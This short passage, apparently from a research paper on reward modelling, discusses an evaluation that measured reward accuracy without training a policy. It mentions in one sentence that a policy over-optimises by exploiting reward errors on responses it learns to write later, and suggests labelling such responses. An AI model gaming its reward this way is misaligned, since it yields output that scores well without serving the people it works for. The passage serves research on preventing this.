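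Melo and colleagues measured only how well their rewards predicted preferences and did not train a language model on them. Their pool also contained responses written before any optimisation, whereas a policy over-optimises by exploiting reward errors on responses it learns to write later. It may therefore help to label some of these later responses too, as Brown and colleagues did in Breakout.
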